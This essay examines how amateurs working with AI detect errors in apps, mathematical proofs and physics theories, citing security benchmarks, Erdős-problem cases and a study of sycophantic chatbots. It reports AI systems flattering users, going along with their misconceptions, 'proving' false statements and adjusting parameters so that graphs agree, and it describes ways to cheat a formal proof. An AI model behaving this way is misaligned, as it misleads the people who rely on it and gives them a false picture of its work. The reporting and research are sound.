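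The chatbot could probably have taught Hanne the physics she needed to reject her own theory. General relativity's treatment of energy is established knowledge, much like the topics on which Contractor and Reyes's students improved. If she had asked whether energy is always conserved in an expanding universe, a good chatbot would very likely have told her that it isn't. But the students wanted to learn about something they knew they didn't understand, whereas Hanne thought she had understood conservation of energy since school. The missing €18 gave her a reason to ask what was wrong with the app, but she never had a similar reason to ask about the theory.

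## Programming, where running the code reveals some errors and hides others

Hanne noticed the missing €18 only because she could run her app. Fast checks are most likely to protect amateurs in programming, where anyone can try the code seconds after the chatbot writes it. Running the code catches many mistakes, but even in one small app, she will learn of some kinds sooner than others.

| Kind of error | Example in a bill-splitting app | When Hanne would notice |
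|---|---|---|
| Broken syntax | A bracket is missing | Before the app starts |
| Crash | The list of flatmates fails to load and the app stops | The first time she opens it |
| Visibly wrong output | Three people owe €54 of a €72 bill | At the first such bill |
| Rare input | Someone saves a bill without ticking any boxes | When somebody first does this |
| Lost data | Two people save a bill in the same second and one replaces the other | When somebody misses the bill |
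| Wrong specification | Hanne asked for every month to start at zero, so unpaid debts vanish | When someone who is owed money does the sums |
| Poor maintainability | The code calculates shares in four separate places | When a later change corrects only some of them |
| Security hole | Strangers can read the bills | Possibly never |

A missing bracket stops code from running, so the error is hard to miss. But if a stranger reads the flatmates' bills, nothing changes on the flatmates' screens to alert them.

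Fixing one error can also introduce another that takes longer to find. Since the dinner, Hanne's app has divided each bill by the number of ticks, so a bill with no ticks makes it divide by zero. A Python program would stop with an error message, but a program in JavaScript, the language that runs in web browsers, would produce a value called Infinity and keep running. Hanne could use her app for a year without finding out which it does if every bill she enters has at least one tick.

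Professional programmers write tests for such cases, but they have to think of the cases first, and Hanne mostly thinks of things that have already happened in her flat.

### A security hole that passes every test

Suppose friends hear about the app, and by spring twelve households use it. It is now a website with user accounts, and it stores the bills in an online database. When Hanne opens the page, her browser requests the bills of household 1 from the database. The request includes a key that identifies the app. Every visitor's browser receives a copy of this key, so it is not secret.

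The database therefore needs its own rule, called row-level security, about which records each user may read or change. The chatbot set up the database without one, and Hanne didn't ask for it because she has never heard of it. She does test the accounts carefully.

1. She logs in and sees her own household's bills.
2. A friend in another flat logs in and sees only that flat's bills.
3. She enters a wrong password, and the site refuses it.
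4. She logs out, and the page shows nothing but the login form.

The app passes all four tests. A stranger who knows a little about websites can still find the database's address and key in the page's code. He can then request all bills instead of one household's, and get the records of all twelve households. He may be able to change them too. Hanne's tests missed this because they all went through the page, and only the page limited each household to its own bills.

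Many real apps have had this kind of hole. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, concerns Lovable, a service that builds apps from plain-language descriptions. Until at least mid-April 2025, inadequate row-level security let strangers read or write to the databases of sites built with Lovable. The entry gives the problem a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data, but customers may not know that they need to do this.

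The Hamburg security firm Crissy Field later examined how much data such apps exposed. According to KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026), the firm found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive and tested the 34,545 that used Supabase, the database service most often connected to Lovable apps. About 71% of these sent database records to a visitor who had not logged in. Many of those records may have been meant for the public, such as a restaurant's menu. But 7,403 projects, about 21% of those tested, sent records containing email addresses, and one forum exposed more than 80,000 user profiles.

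Another security firm, Red Access, found about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items built with Lovable and similar tools. About 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), which confirmed several cases. Some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. An employee who never opened the settings would have had a working app and no sign that search engines were listing it.

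Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a similar problem on a larger scale. *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026) reports that Moltbook's founder said openly that AI had generated the whole product and that he hadn't written a line of code. The security firm Wiz then found that anyone could read and change its database. The exposed data included 35,000 email addresses, private messages between agents, and 1.5 million access tokens, which work much like passwords. Anyone who found the database could have posted as any agent on the site.

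These cases show that an app can work well enough to attract thousands of users while its database is open to everyone. We can't tell from them how often amateurs make such mistakes compared with professionals, because the surveys didn't establish whether the people who built the apps could program, and Moltbook's founder may be able to.

### Code that works and code that is secure

In 2023, before the term "vibe coding" existed, Neil Perry and colleagues reported that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant in that experiment was far weaker than current ones, which can often build a whole feature correctly on the first attempt.

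Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested whether working features written by AI agents are also secure. Their benchmark, SusVibes, contains 186 features from real open-source projects. A human programmer had originally written each one with a security hole that someone later repaired. The researchers removed the feature and asked an AI agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. They then tested whether the new version worked and, separately, whether the hole had returned.

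The agent that most often produced working features used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and succeeded in 57% of the tasks. Only 11.8% of its attempts were both working and secure, so about four-fifths of its working features had a security flaw.

One of the security flaws was in the code that checks passwords for Django, a popular tool for building websites. Checking a password takes a measurable amount of time. The secure version spends that time even if an account has no usable password, while the agent's version answered immediately for those accounts. By timing the replies, an attacker could work out which usernames existed. Trying the login page would not have revealed the flaw, because it still accepted right passwords and refused wrong ones.

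Later models do better, but the gap remains. The security company Endor Labs uses an extended version of SusVibes in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks in seven programming languages, based on 150 other vulnerabilities.

| Benchmark | Agents tested | Best result for working code | Best result for code that works and is secure |
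|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2025 models | 57.0% | 12.9% |
| Endor Labs | Models up to May 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | Six leading models of 2026 | 91.3% | 25.1% |

All these tasks come from places where real software had a vulnerability, so they are harder than average, and the figures don't mean that three-quarters of all AI-written code is insecure. They also don't mean that people would have done better, since the original code had the same vulnerabilities. Endor Labs sells a tool for making AI-written code safer, so it has an interest in finding problems. But Wu and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that develops AI models, reached a similar result with different tasks.

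Endor Labs' results also show how little a user can learn about security from running the code. The programming tool Cursor produced working code in 84.9% of tasks with either GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. The code was also secure in 24.0% of tasks with GPT-5.5, but in only 11.2% with Claude Opus 4.6. An amateur who tried both would have had no reason to prefer the safer one.

Even thorough testing can miss a security hole. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the model Kimi-K3 had to write code that imports uploaded files. It found and fixed a problem with damaged files and ended with 33 checks of its own. Its code passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four security tests. It had used a standard file reader that executes instructions hidden in a file, so a malicious upload could make the server create objects of the attacker's choosing. Two other models used the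 safe version of the same reader.

The agents were best at avoiding security flaws that careful programming prevents anyway. They did worst where the code needed a rule that nobody had stated, such as who may do something or which data to withhold. In tasks involving memory errors, 34.3% of attempts produced code that worked and was secure. In tasks where the danger was revealing information, only one of 144 attempts did. Hanne's database has this second kind of flaw. In her request, she described what the flatmates should be able to see, but not what strangers shouldn't.

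She could have asked for a secure app. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every task, asking for code free of any plausible vulnerabilities. This raised the share of GPT-5.6-Sol's solutions that were both working and secure from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the number that worked fell only slightly. Two other models improved by about 16 percentage points each, but a fourth hardly changed. In Zhao and colleagues' earlier experiment, telling the agent exactly which type of vulnerability to avoid raised its score only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

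A reminder is well worth adding, but more than half the solutions still failed with one, and the tasks about revealing information still ranked near the bottom. Hanne would also have to know to include the reminder, and the finished app would look the same to her whether or not the reminder had worked.

### When the score is visible but the cause is not

A programmer who introduces a security hole gets no signal that it is there. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, novices could see how well their program was doing after every change, but an agreeable chatbot still misled most of them.

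The participants were 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning, in which a program learns from examples to make predictions. Each had to improve two faulty programs, one that predicted which people had high incomes and one that predicted the quality of wine. The researchers had planted four errors in each program, such as failing to account for one group being ten times as large as the other.

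Every participant used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, with the order and pairing balanced across the group. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A separate model, given the planted errors, first identified the participant's misunderstanding and passed it to whichever chatbot was in use. The researchers instructed only the highly sycophantic chatbot to go along with the misunderstanding. The two chatbots did about equally well on general computer science questions.

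Participants wrote down their own ideas about what was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes with the chatbot. Bo and colleagues measured the result as

relative improvement = (final score − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

where the best score is that of a program with all four errors fixed. A result of 0% means no progress and 100% means a complete repair.

| | Less sycophantic chatbot | Highly sycophantic chatbot |
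|---|---|---|
| Average relative improvement | 49.3% | 4.8% |
| Standard deviation (spread between people) | 41.2 | 63.0 |
| Interactions in which people followed unhelpful advice | 3% | 47.4% |

The 4.8% improvement is too small to distinguish from no improvement. The spread was so large that some participants must have finished with a worse program than they started with. Participants brought a similar number of misconceptions to each chatbot and relied on both about equally, so the difference came from how the chatbots handled those misconceptions.

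One reason the scores didn't help them enough is that there were several, and the instructions didn't specify which one mattered. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,100 have high incomes. A useless program that labels everyone as low-income is right about 1,000 people, so its accuracy is 91%. A better program finds 60 of the high earners but wrongly labels 90 other people as high-income, so its accuracy is only 88%.

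Bo and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of people labelled rich who are rich, here 60 out of 150, or 0.40. Recall is the share of rich people the program finds, here 60 out of 100, or 0.60.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / (0.40 + 0.60) = 0.48

The useless program finds no one, so its F1 score is 0. A novice who judged the program by its accuracy would mistake a real improvement for a step backwards and might undo it.

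The scores also didn't indicate a cause. Any of the four planted errors could lower them, and so could a new error the participant had just added. Hanne's missing €18 was easier, because she could leave the diagnosis to the chatbot. The students had to start with a theory of what was wrong, and the sycophantic chatbot worked from that theory.

Participants also had little time, and most managed between two and ten exchanges. One received irrelevant code from the sycophantic chatbot and spent several exchanges trying and failing to get it to run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the participant said afterwards. The error messages were fast and accurate, but the code wouldn't have helped even if it had run.

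Participants did learn something from their scores, since they rated their improvement higher with the less sycophantic chatbot. But they rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable. Some blamed themselves, including one who thought the session with the sycophantic chatbot had gone badly because their own questions were uninformed. In interviews, 17 of the 24 participants (71%) didn't notice the sycophancy. Twelve of these saw no difference between the chatbots, and five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or tone.

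The gap between the two chatbots is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers built one to agree with users, while the other relied on a model that had the answers. They also told participants to state their hypotheses, which gave the first chatbot more to agree with. The participants were few, came from one university and had very little time to notice anything odd. Those who used AI more often were less affected. Everyone worked with a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the sycophantic one was worse than no help.

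Even so, the experiment suggests that not every visible result will protect an amateur. A score can show that a program is still bad without correcting the amateur's wrong explanation of why.

### Why programmers can't tell how fast they are

Experienced programmers also lack feedback on some parts of their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran in early 2025 with 16 developers working on open-source projects they had known for five years on average. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of 246 tasks.

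Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI. At those rates, a task that would take an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, while the developers believed it had taken 48.

Running the code showed the developers whether a task was finished, but it could not correct this belief, because they did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Poor maintainability is hard to notice for a similar reason. If Hanne's app calculates shares in four places, every change takes longer than it should, but she has no tidier version of the app to compare it with.

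The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. Ten of them had been in the first trial, and AI cut their task time by an estimated 18%, with a plausible range from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with a range from a 15% cut to a 9% increase, so both results are consistent with no effect.

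METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put people off. It believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

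Other evidence points to larger gains. In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers typically reported working three times as fast with AI. They estimated smaller increases in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve, though some of his colleagues disagree. His estimate assumes that each line of code is as good as before, which is hard to judge by running the code.

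The survey gives some reasons to doubt people's own estimates. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The developers in the first trial may have been wrong about tools that weren't yet much help. Today's programmers may be right that AI makes them faster, but they would probably feel faster even if it didn't.

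### Two kinds of failure in one app

The quality of feedback therefore varies between properties of the same program. Hanne gets excellent feedback on whether the totals are right, poor feedback on whether the code will be easy to change, and none on whether strangers can read the database. Months of correct totals give her good reason to trust the arithmetic, but she could easily come to trust the database's security too, because she sees the whole app as one thing that works.

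The open database is a silent error, like the one in her theory, and more depends on it as each new household adds its bills. The main difference is that the database can be checked quickly. Crissy Field could look for exposed records in 34,545 projects, and a programmer could test Hanne's app in minutes by requesting bills from the database without logging in. Hanne hasn't run that check because she doesn't know about it.

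The app is also easier to repair than the theory. A programmer could probably add the missing rule in an afternoon without changing the rest of the app, while correcting the first page of the theory would mean discarding nearly all of the other thirty-nine. But the new rule would protect the bills only from then on, and Hanne might never find out whether anyone had already copied them.

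## Mathematics, where a proof can be checked line by line

A programmer could find the hole in Hanne's database within minutes, but she has never asked one to look. Amateurs who use AI for mathematics are in a similar position. Anyone with the right training can check whether each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones, without needing a telescope or decades of data. Amateurs usually lack that training, so the check protects them only if another person or a computer does it.

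### Liam Price and problem #1196

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website where anyone can comment. On 13 April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave problem #1196 to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. He knew nothing about the problem's history, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that his prompt contained only the problem statement. The model produced a proof in about 80 minutes.

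Accounts of Price's education differ. *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that he studied some mathematics in college but left before finishing. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that he has not yet attended university. Either way, he was an amateur, since by his own assessment he doesn't understand enough mathematics to verify the proofs he gets from AI.

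The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. One example is {2, 5, 9, 21}. Each number n adds 1/(n log n) to the set's score, where log is the natural logarithm, so this set scores

0.72 + 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.91

Large numbers add very little to the score, but a set can contain infinitely many of them. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if every number in a primitive set is at least x, the score can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, had previously lowered the limit to about 1.399. The new proof lowered it to 1, as conjectured.

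A computer can calculate the score of any finite set, but there are infinitely many sets, so only a general argument can settle the question. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) gives a polished version of such an argument, which in outline has four steps.

1. Build a random chain of numbers in which each divides the next, such as 1, 2, 4, 12.
2. A primitive set can contain at most one number from the chain, because otherwise one of its members would divide another.
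3. The chances that the chain passes through each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1.
4. Choose the chain so that it passes through each large number n with a probability very close to 1/(n log n). The score then can't be much above 1.

The first three steps need little more than school mathematics. The hard part is finding a chain that makes the fourth step work. GPT-5.4 Pro found one using a formula that was well known in related areas but nobody had applied to this problem. An amateur could follow most of the outline and still not know whether the fourth step was right.

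Price sent the proof to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge who had worked with him before. Barreto recognised that it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw proof was "actually quite poor" and that it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, then shortened it. Barreto also used software from the company Math, Inc. to check the proof, according to Castelvecchi.

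Three weeks after Price's prompt, he and seven others, including Barreto, Lichtman and Tao, released a paper that used the method to prove several more conjectures. In his blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Tao (2026) distinguishes generating a proof from verifying it and digesting it. AI tools had made the first two extremely fast, but experts still had to digest the proof slowly and relate it to the rest of the field.

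### What Price could have known by himself

Before anyone else looked at it, Price had something that he said "looked like a right solution". He usually gives a proof to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeats this until the proof seems to hold. This probably removes some errors, but Castelvecchi reports that language models still miss many mistakes in proofs and flag some that don't exist.

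A December 2025 experiment gives a rough idea of how much such a proof was worth. Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a Google DeepMind research agent on every Erdős problem that Bloom's site then listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). The agent checked its own answers, and mathematicians graded the ones that passed.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
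| Answers that passed the AI's own check | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions, some of them partial | 5 |

By these figures, a proof that had passed the AI's check had about a one in three chance of being technically correct and a one in fifteen chance of answering the intended question. GPT-5.4 Pro was a newer model, so Price's odds were probably better, but he couldn't have found out how much better by reading the proof.

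Price had seen one run of the model, which later turned out to be good at this problem. According to the discussion on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #1196*, the consultancy Arb Research ran it ten more times, asking it not to search the internet. Eight runs produced a claimed proof, and some of them contained ideas that went into the published paper. Tao had suggested such an experiment because people were trying thousands of AI runs on Erdős problems and reporting almost only the successes.

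He also couldn't tell whether the proof was new. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto had announced that he and Price had used AI to solve problem #333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and said it was the second time this had happened to him. Similarly, problem #397 turned out to match a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

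These false alarms ended quickly because experts read the comments on the site that listed the problems, and because another person could demonstrate the error by producing the old paper.

### Proofs that nobody reads

Other amateurs get no such answer. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical background are posting many more papers of 100 to 200 pages, in which AI has generated the proof, checked it and written it up. He said of a typical paper that "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it".

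In *Blog posts from 2026*, the set theorist Karagila (2026) mentions that some papers on arXiv, where mathematicians share work before publication, were clearly prepared with a chatbot. The papers contained obvious mistakes, but Karagila asks to whom the mistakes would be obvious. The Aperiodical reports that arXiv holds authors fully responsible for everything in their papers, including errors that AI introduced, but an amateur can accept that responsibility and still be unable to find the errors.

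One reason for the wrong proofs is that AI models have tended to offer a proof of whatever the user asked them to prove. In BrokenMath, a test from 2025, Ivo Petrov and colleagues altered competition problems to make the statements false and asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model they tested, accepted the false statement 29% of the time.

The best models are now far ahead of GPT-5 and can contradict what people expect. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians had generally believed. But the way a user describes a problem can still affect the result. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they presented the problem as easier than it was. This helped with true statements, but it could presumably also lead a model to "prove" a false one.

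The public record doesn't show what share of amateurs' AI-assisted proofs are correct or how that share changed during 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote Tao's complaint that people announce successes and not failures. Controlled tests include the failures, but they cover AI systems working without amateurs.

| Test | Problems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, December 2025 | 700 open Erdős problems | 13 correct answers to the intended question |
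| DeepMind's formal proof search, May 2026 | 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems | 9 settled |
| First Proof, second round, 2026 | 10 problems with unpublished solutions | 7 received at least one passing grade |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, from August 2026 | 68 especially difficult open Erdős problems | Best of five models solved 3% |

The problems and rules differ too much for these results to show a trend. AI became much better at mathematics during the year, and Epoch AI (2026) has since listed 17 of the 68 difficult problems as solved, by AI or by people. But the share of amateur papers that are correct may not have risen, since better models also let people attempt harder problems and produce longer proofs.

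Finding the errors by hand takes a lot of work. First Proof's organisers needed thirty expert referees for 39 AI-generated answers, with two or three per answer. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, proposes an open site where mathematicians could examine and correct AI-generated results, because he doubts that journals can cope with them. The site would still need mathematicians willing to read 200 pages by someone they don't know.

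### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that can do some of this work by checking each step of a proof written in a formal language. The author supplies a precise statement and a proof. A small program at the core of Lean, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. For example, Lean won't accept a step that cancels x from both sides of ax = bx without a proof that x isn't zero.

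The check is no less independent when AI writes the formal proof, because the kernel applies the same rules to every proof. Barreto used AI this way in January 2026 for problem #728, when GPT-5.2 Pro found a solution and an AI tool called Aristotle produced a version that Lean could verify. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026), from the DeepMind team behind the May test, describes a basic agent that alternates between writing a proof and running Lean. Mathematics done this way resembles Hanne's app, where a failure leads to another attempt within minutes.

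Until recently, few research results could be checked this way, because Lean's library lacked much of the mathematics they relied on. In May, Castelvecchi described #1196 as a rare case that software could formalise automatically. By August, OpenAI had released results on ten open problems, each with a Lean proof, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. An amateur with a genuine proof is therefore much more likely to get it verified than she was at the start of the year.

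### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to make sure that this is the statement the author meant. Suppose Hanne asks a chatbot to prove the twin prime conjecture, a famous and very hard problem. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and the conjecture is that there are infinitely many of them. The chatbot writes the following statement in Lean's language:

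*For every number n, there are primes p and q, both larger than n, that differ by at most 2.*

It then proves the statement in three steps.

1. There are infinitely many primes, so choose a prime p larger than n.
2. Let q be the same number as p.
3. Both are primes larger than n, and they differ by 0, which is at most 2.

Every step is valid, and Lean accepts the proof. But the statement doesn't require p and q to be different, so Hanne has proved only that there are infinitely many primes. If she added the missing condition, Lean would reject the second step. She is unlikely to notice the omission, especially if she sees the statement only in formal notation next to a message that the proof is correct.

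Answers to research problems can also be correct but miss the intended question. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, 50 of the 63 technically correct answers relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, and the solution was often trivial. For problem #75, the agent correctly solved a harder question, but experts then found that Erdős's published wording was flawed. The DeepMind team's nine Lean-verified results had similar complications. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, they covered seven problems and unambiguously resolved only four.

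A person or an AI could also cheat in a formal proof by adding the conjecture itself as an axiom and then "proving" it in one line. Lean also has a placeholder called "sorry", which lets an author leave a gap and continue, though Lean gives a warning. An author could also redefine "prime" to make the theorem easy to prove.

Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this with a program called Comparator. It requires the submitted statement, and every definition it depends on, to be identical to a trusted copy. It also allows only Lean's three standard axioms and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. This works well for known problems, where an expert can prepare the trusted copy. For their test, Bloom reviewed the statements that an AI had translated. If Hanne invents her own theorem, she won't have a trusted copy unless she finds someone to write one.

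Even a correct proof of the right statement may be old or uninteresting. Feng and colleagues first counted nine new solutions by their agent, but the number fell to five as they searched the literature and consulted outside experts. They judged none of the five substantial enough for a research paper. Searching the literature and working out what the problems meant took them longer than checking the proofs, and Lean could not have helped with either task.

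### A counterexample that anyone can test

Some mathematical claims are easy to check even without a proof assistant. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squeezes space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

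Baez (2026) gives the counterexample, which turns x, y and z into three new numbers:

- First: y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³
- Second: 3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y
- Third: 2x − x³z − 3x²y

Take x = 0, y = 0 and z = −1/4. Almost everything vanishes, and the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). Now take x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2. Then xy + 1 and 3xy + 4 both equal −1/2, which gives

- First: 9/16 − 13/16 = −1/4
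- Second: −27/8 + 39/8 − 12/8 = 0
- Third: 2 − 13/2 + 9/2 = 0

Two different starting points lead to the same result, so no map can undo this one, since it would have to send that result back to both points. The remaining step, checking that the determinant is the same everywhere, is tedious by hand, but algebra software quickly shows that it is always −2. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified the result in another proof assistant, Isabelle, in an entry dated the day of Alpöge's announcement.

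Tao noted that month that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Alpöge is a professional, but an amateur with the same formulas could have confirmed them without understanding how the AI had found them. Price could not check his theorem this way, because it covers infinitely many sets and a mistake anywhere in the argument could have invalidated the proof.

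Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, describes asking Claude, a couple of days after someone found a counterexample to the conjecture, what mathematicians had believed beforehand. Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the conjecture was still open. An amateur who relied on that answer would have rejected a correct result that she could have checked herself with arithmetic.

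## Speculative physics, where little refutes a theory in time

Anyone who can do arithmetic can check most of the Jacobian counterexample, and its correctness depends only on mathematics. A theory of dark energy also has to describe the universe, so it can be wrong even if its mathematics is flawless, and finding out can take longer than a career.

### Few experiments and vague predictions

Physicists have tested their existing theories so thoroughly that a new one has to make almost the same predictions wherever anyone has measured. It can differ only where measurement is hard, such as at very high energies, across billions of light years or in the first moments after the Big Bang. Distinguishing the new theory from the existing ones may require a new particle accelerator or a survey of millions of galaxies.

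Professionals have this problem too. In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Woit complains that Harvard hosted a conference to celebrate 25 years of a theory of extra dimensions that he had assumed was abandoned long ago. He argues that fundamental physics has no mechanism for recognising and suppressing bad work. That is one critic's opinion, but experiments in the field don't expose bad work quickly.

A theory also has to make a definite prediction before an experiment can contradict it. General relativity predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice as much as Newton's theory suggested. Measurements during the 1919 eclipse could have shown that Einstein was wrong. Hanne could explain dark energy whether it weakened or grew, so no news about it could count against her theory.

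*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* describes this problem as common in supposed breakthroughs. The ideas tend to be expressed in imprecise terms and make no concrete claim about the world. One reader of the post objected that a theory can be useful without new predictions if it makes the same predictions as the current theory in a simpler way. That is a fair point, but Hanne would still have to work out what her theory predicts to show that it agrees with the current one.

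### Checks that take minutes

Physicists can reject many theories without a new experiment.

| Check | Example of what it rejects | What the person running it has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Units | An equation that sets a length equal to a time | The units of every symbol, including newly invented ones |
| Limiting cases | A theory of gravity that gets the planets' orbits wrong | Which established result should reappear, and under what conditions |
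| Conservation laws | A machine that gives out more energy than it takes in | Which laws apply to the situation |
| Existing data | A particle that accelerators would already have produced | Which measurements exist and how precise they are |

A physicist runs some of these checks almost automatically while reading. An amateur often doesn't know which check to use or what a failure would look like. Hanne did use a conservation law, but she applied it where it doesn't hold.

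AI can run such checks quickly once somebody names them. When Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, he had to tell it which of the field's standard cross-checks to apply to its own results. It then ran each one in about five minutes, and each exposed errors in the equations or the code.

Schwartz also found that the model had adjusted parameters to make graphs agree. The formula the whole paper relied on was wrong because the model had copied it from a different physical system without changing it. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz, an expert in the subject, needed hours to work out that it was the problem.

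### Two checks on Hanne's theory

Hanne's theory fails at least two of these checks. Both need only school arithmetic and a few facts from cosmology.

One is conservation of energy, the principle she started from. If a region of space that expands with the universe contains 100 units of energy today, about 68 of them are dark energy and only about 0.005 are light.

Nearly eight billion years ago, distances in the universe were half what they are now, so the region had an eighth of its present volume. As far as astronomers can tell, the amount of dark energy in each cubic metre has changed little since then. The region therefore held about 68 / 8 = 8.5 units of dark energy, and the other 59.5 have appeared since. Over the same period, the wavelength of the light doubled and its energy halved, from 0.01 units to 0.005. Light lost 0.005 units, and

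59.5 / 0.005 = 11,900

Hanne's theory needs about 12,000 times as much energy as light has lost. Unlike general relativity, her theory requires the two amounts to match.

She can hide the shortfall with her adjustable number. If she sets it to 12,000, she gets the right amount of dark energy, but space gains 12,000 units of energy for every unit that light loses, which breaks the law she was trying to save. She could instead count the energy that light lost in the very early universe, when there was far more of it. But a fixed amount of energy would have thinned out as space expanded, as matter does, and dark energy hardly thins out.

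The other check uses existing data, and she can't avoid it by choosing a different number. In her theory, the push on space depends on how much energy light is losing at the time. When distances were half what they are now, each cubic metre contained eight times as much matter. It also contained eight times as many particles of light, each with twice the energy, so the light in it had sixteen times as much energy.

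The push should therefore have been at least twice as strong then, relative to the pull of matter, as it is today. But observations of exploding stars indicate that the expansion was still slowing down then and began to speed up only about six billion years ago. Changing Hanne's number would make no difference, because the number multiplies the push by the same amount at both times.

This calculation also undermines her theory's apparent agreement with the news that dark energy may be weakening. Her theory predicts that dark energy weakens at least sixteenfold each time distances double, but the galaxy survey suggested a much smaller change. The theory seemed to match the news only because nobody had quantified the weakening.

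A cosmologist could do all this with a quick, rough calculation, and so could a good chatbot if Hanne asked it whether light had lost enough energy. She had asked it only which value of her number would give 68%.

### Signs of a false breakthrough

eggsyntax lists features that supposed AI-assisted breakthroughs tend to share. The person has usually had a long conversation with the AI, or has its memory feature turned on, and hasn't published research in the field. The AI has often written the code or put the idea into mathematical terms. The idea may combine several fields, with new terminology and words such as "quantum", "fractal", "recursive" and "coherence".

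The AI may have praised the person as well as the idea, or told them they aren't crazy. Sometimes it has treated their scepticism as a sign that the idea is valid. Meanwhile, the experts they write to don't reply. The astrophysicist Ethan Siegel described a similar pattern in an essay on "vibe physics".

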